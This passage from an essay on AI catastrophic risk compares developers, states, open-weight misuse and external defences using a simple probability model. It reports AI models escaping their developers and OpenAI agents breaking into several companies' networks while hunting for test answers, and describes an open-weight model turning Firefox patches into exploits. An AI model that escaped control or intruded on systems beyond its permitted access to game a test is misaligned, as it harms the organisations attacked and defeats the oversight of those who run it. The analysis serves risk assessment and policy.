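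In the model, this position requires each of 15 developers to have about a 1 in 300 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to a 5% yearly risk. That isn't absurd, given that three leading companies found in a single summer that their own AI models had escaped. But every known escape ended with limited damage, and nobody knows what fraction of future escapes would be catastrophic.

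One objection is that the leading companies also have the most safety staff and the most to lose, while followers will have similar systems a few months later, often with fewer precautions. This difference would matter most if control turned out to be possible but expensive, because the leaders might pay for it and the followers might not. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the leaders will run into the problem first.

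The position is stronger if companies are also to blame for what others do with the weights they publish. Whether well-funded developers dominate misuse risk as well therefore depends partly on whether we ask who commits the act or whose decision could have prevented it. The second question is more useful for choosing where to intervene.

### The case that states dominate

Governments are the only actors known to have built biological weapons on a scale that could kill millions. The Soviet Union did so without AI. For a programme like that, c is 1. Two such programmes, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, would create a combined risk of about 1% a year, ten times the risk from the 10,000 modifiers with poor access.

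Most of the catastrophic risk from states would exist without AI. A government with experienced weapons scientists gains less from a chatbot's advice than an amateur might, so states could account for much of the world's catastrophic risk but a smaller share of the risk that AI adds. States also risk retaliation against their territory, cities and leaders. Several governments have had biological weapons since the Second World War, but none has used them in a mass attack.

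War could quickly change this for several governments at once. Officials who expected to lose a war for national survival might rush an unreliable system into use because they feared defeat more than loss of control. Secrecy adds to the danger, since a military laboratory whose agents escaped would have reason to hide it, as the Soviet army hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. When OpenAI's agents broke into a company, the company announced it and could press for an explanation. A foreign government that found a military agent in its networks might instead take it for a deliberate attack.

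For now, few states could build a frontier AI system of their own and lose control of it. Even China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A state programme at the frontier would probably rely on the companies that already train the leading models, but with more secrecy and fewer outside checks. Unless a government takes over frontier development or goes to war, states seem less likely than companies to cause a loss of control.

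### The case that widely available misuse dominates

The argument that widespread misuse dominates catastrophic risk starts from the large number of people who could misuse a model. If an open-weight model allowed amateurs to kill on a large scale, even a tiny fraction of users misusing it would be too many, and nobody could withdraw it. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so this could happen within months of the first closed model gaining the ability.

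Hacking ability can spread quickly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A few years ago, this work required specialists. But a browser attack is mainly useful for stealing from people or spying on them, so access to hacking tools is good evidence about c for crime but poor evidence about c for mass death.

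For biological weapons, history provides a rough check. Counting Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, about one group has sought mass death every 20 years. Suppose AI gives each such group a 3.2% chance of success, as in the earlier example of a group facing four obstacles. The yearly risk would then be about 0.16%. If AI gave each group a 50% chance, the risk would be about 2.5%. If easier weapons also attracted ten times as many attempts, it would be about 22%.

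These results differ by a factor of more than 100, and current evidence doesn't show which is closest. Laboratory trials suggest that a lack of practical skill still holds novices back, at least with the models of 2025, which favours the low end. But few people try things that look impossible, so the past rate of attempts could be a poor guide once success looks likely. Widespread misuse probably doesn't dominate catastrophic risk today, but it could soon after a company publishes a model that supplies the missing biological skill, perhaps with little warning.

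### The case that defences matter more than any developer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether developers should be the focus. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a model usually can't tell what someone will do with its answer. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or part of a fraud. The model gets the same request in both cases, but an email service can check the sender and the link, and a browser can block the fake website, whichever model the attacker used.

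Their argument amounts to adding a fourth number to the formula, the chance d that an attempt gets past society's defences:

P = 1 − (1 − cad)^N

If d is a half, the risk from the 10,000 modifiers with good access falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. The same defence would also reduce the risk from criminals and governments that safety rules barely affect, without anyone having to identify them. That is an advantage over any policy that depends on persuading every developer.

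Open-weight models can strengthen defences as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The Firefox test supports the critic, since the attacks were derived from the fixes, which made users easier to attack until they installed the update.

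Defences also need time, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a chance to prepare. That gap of four to seven months is long enough for a well-run company to install its updates and check its most important systems, but not to make a vaccine. The first Covid vaccines took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and vaccinating most people took far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for fraud and hacking than for pandemics, where a developer that withholds a dangerous model may prevent deaths that no later defence could.

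Loss of control is an even bigger problem for their position. Outside defences would limit the damage an escaped agent could do, and Hugging Face did detect the attack before OpenAI had publicly explained it. But OpenAI's agents got through the defences of several companies while only looking for the answers to a test.
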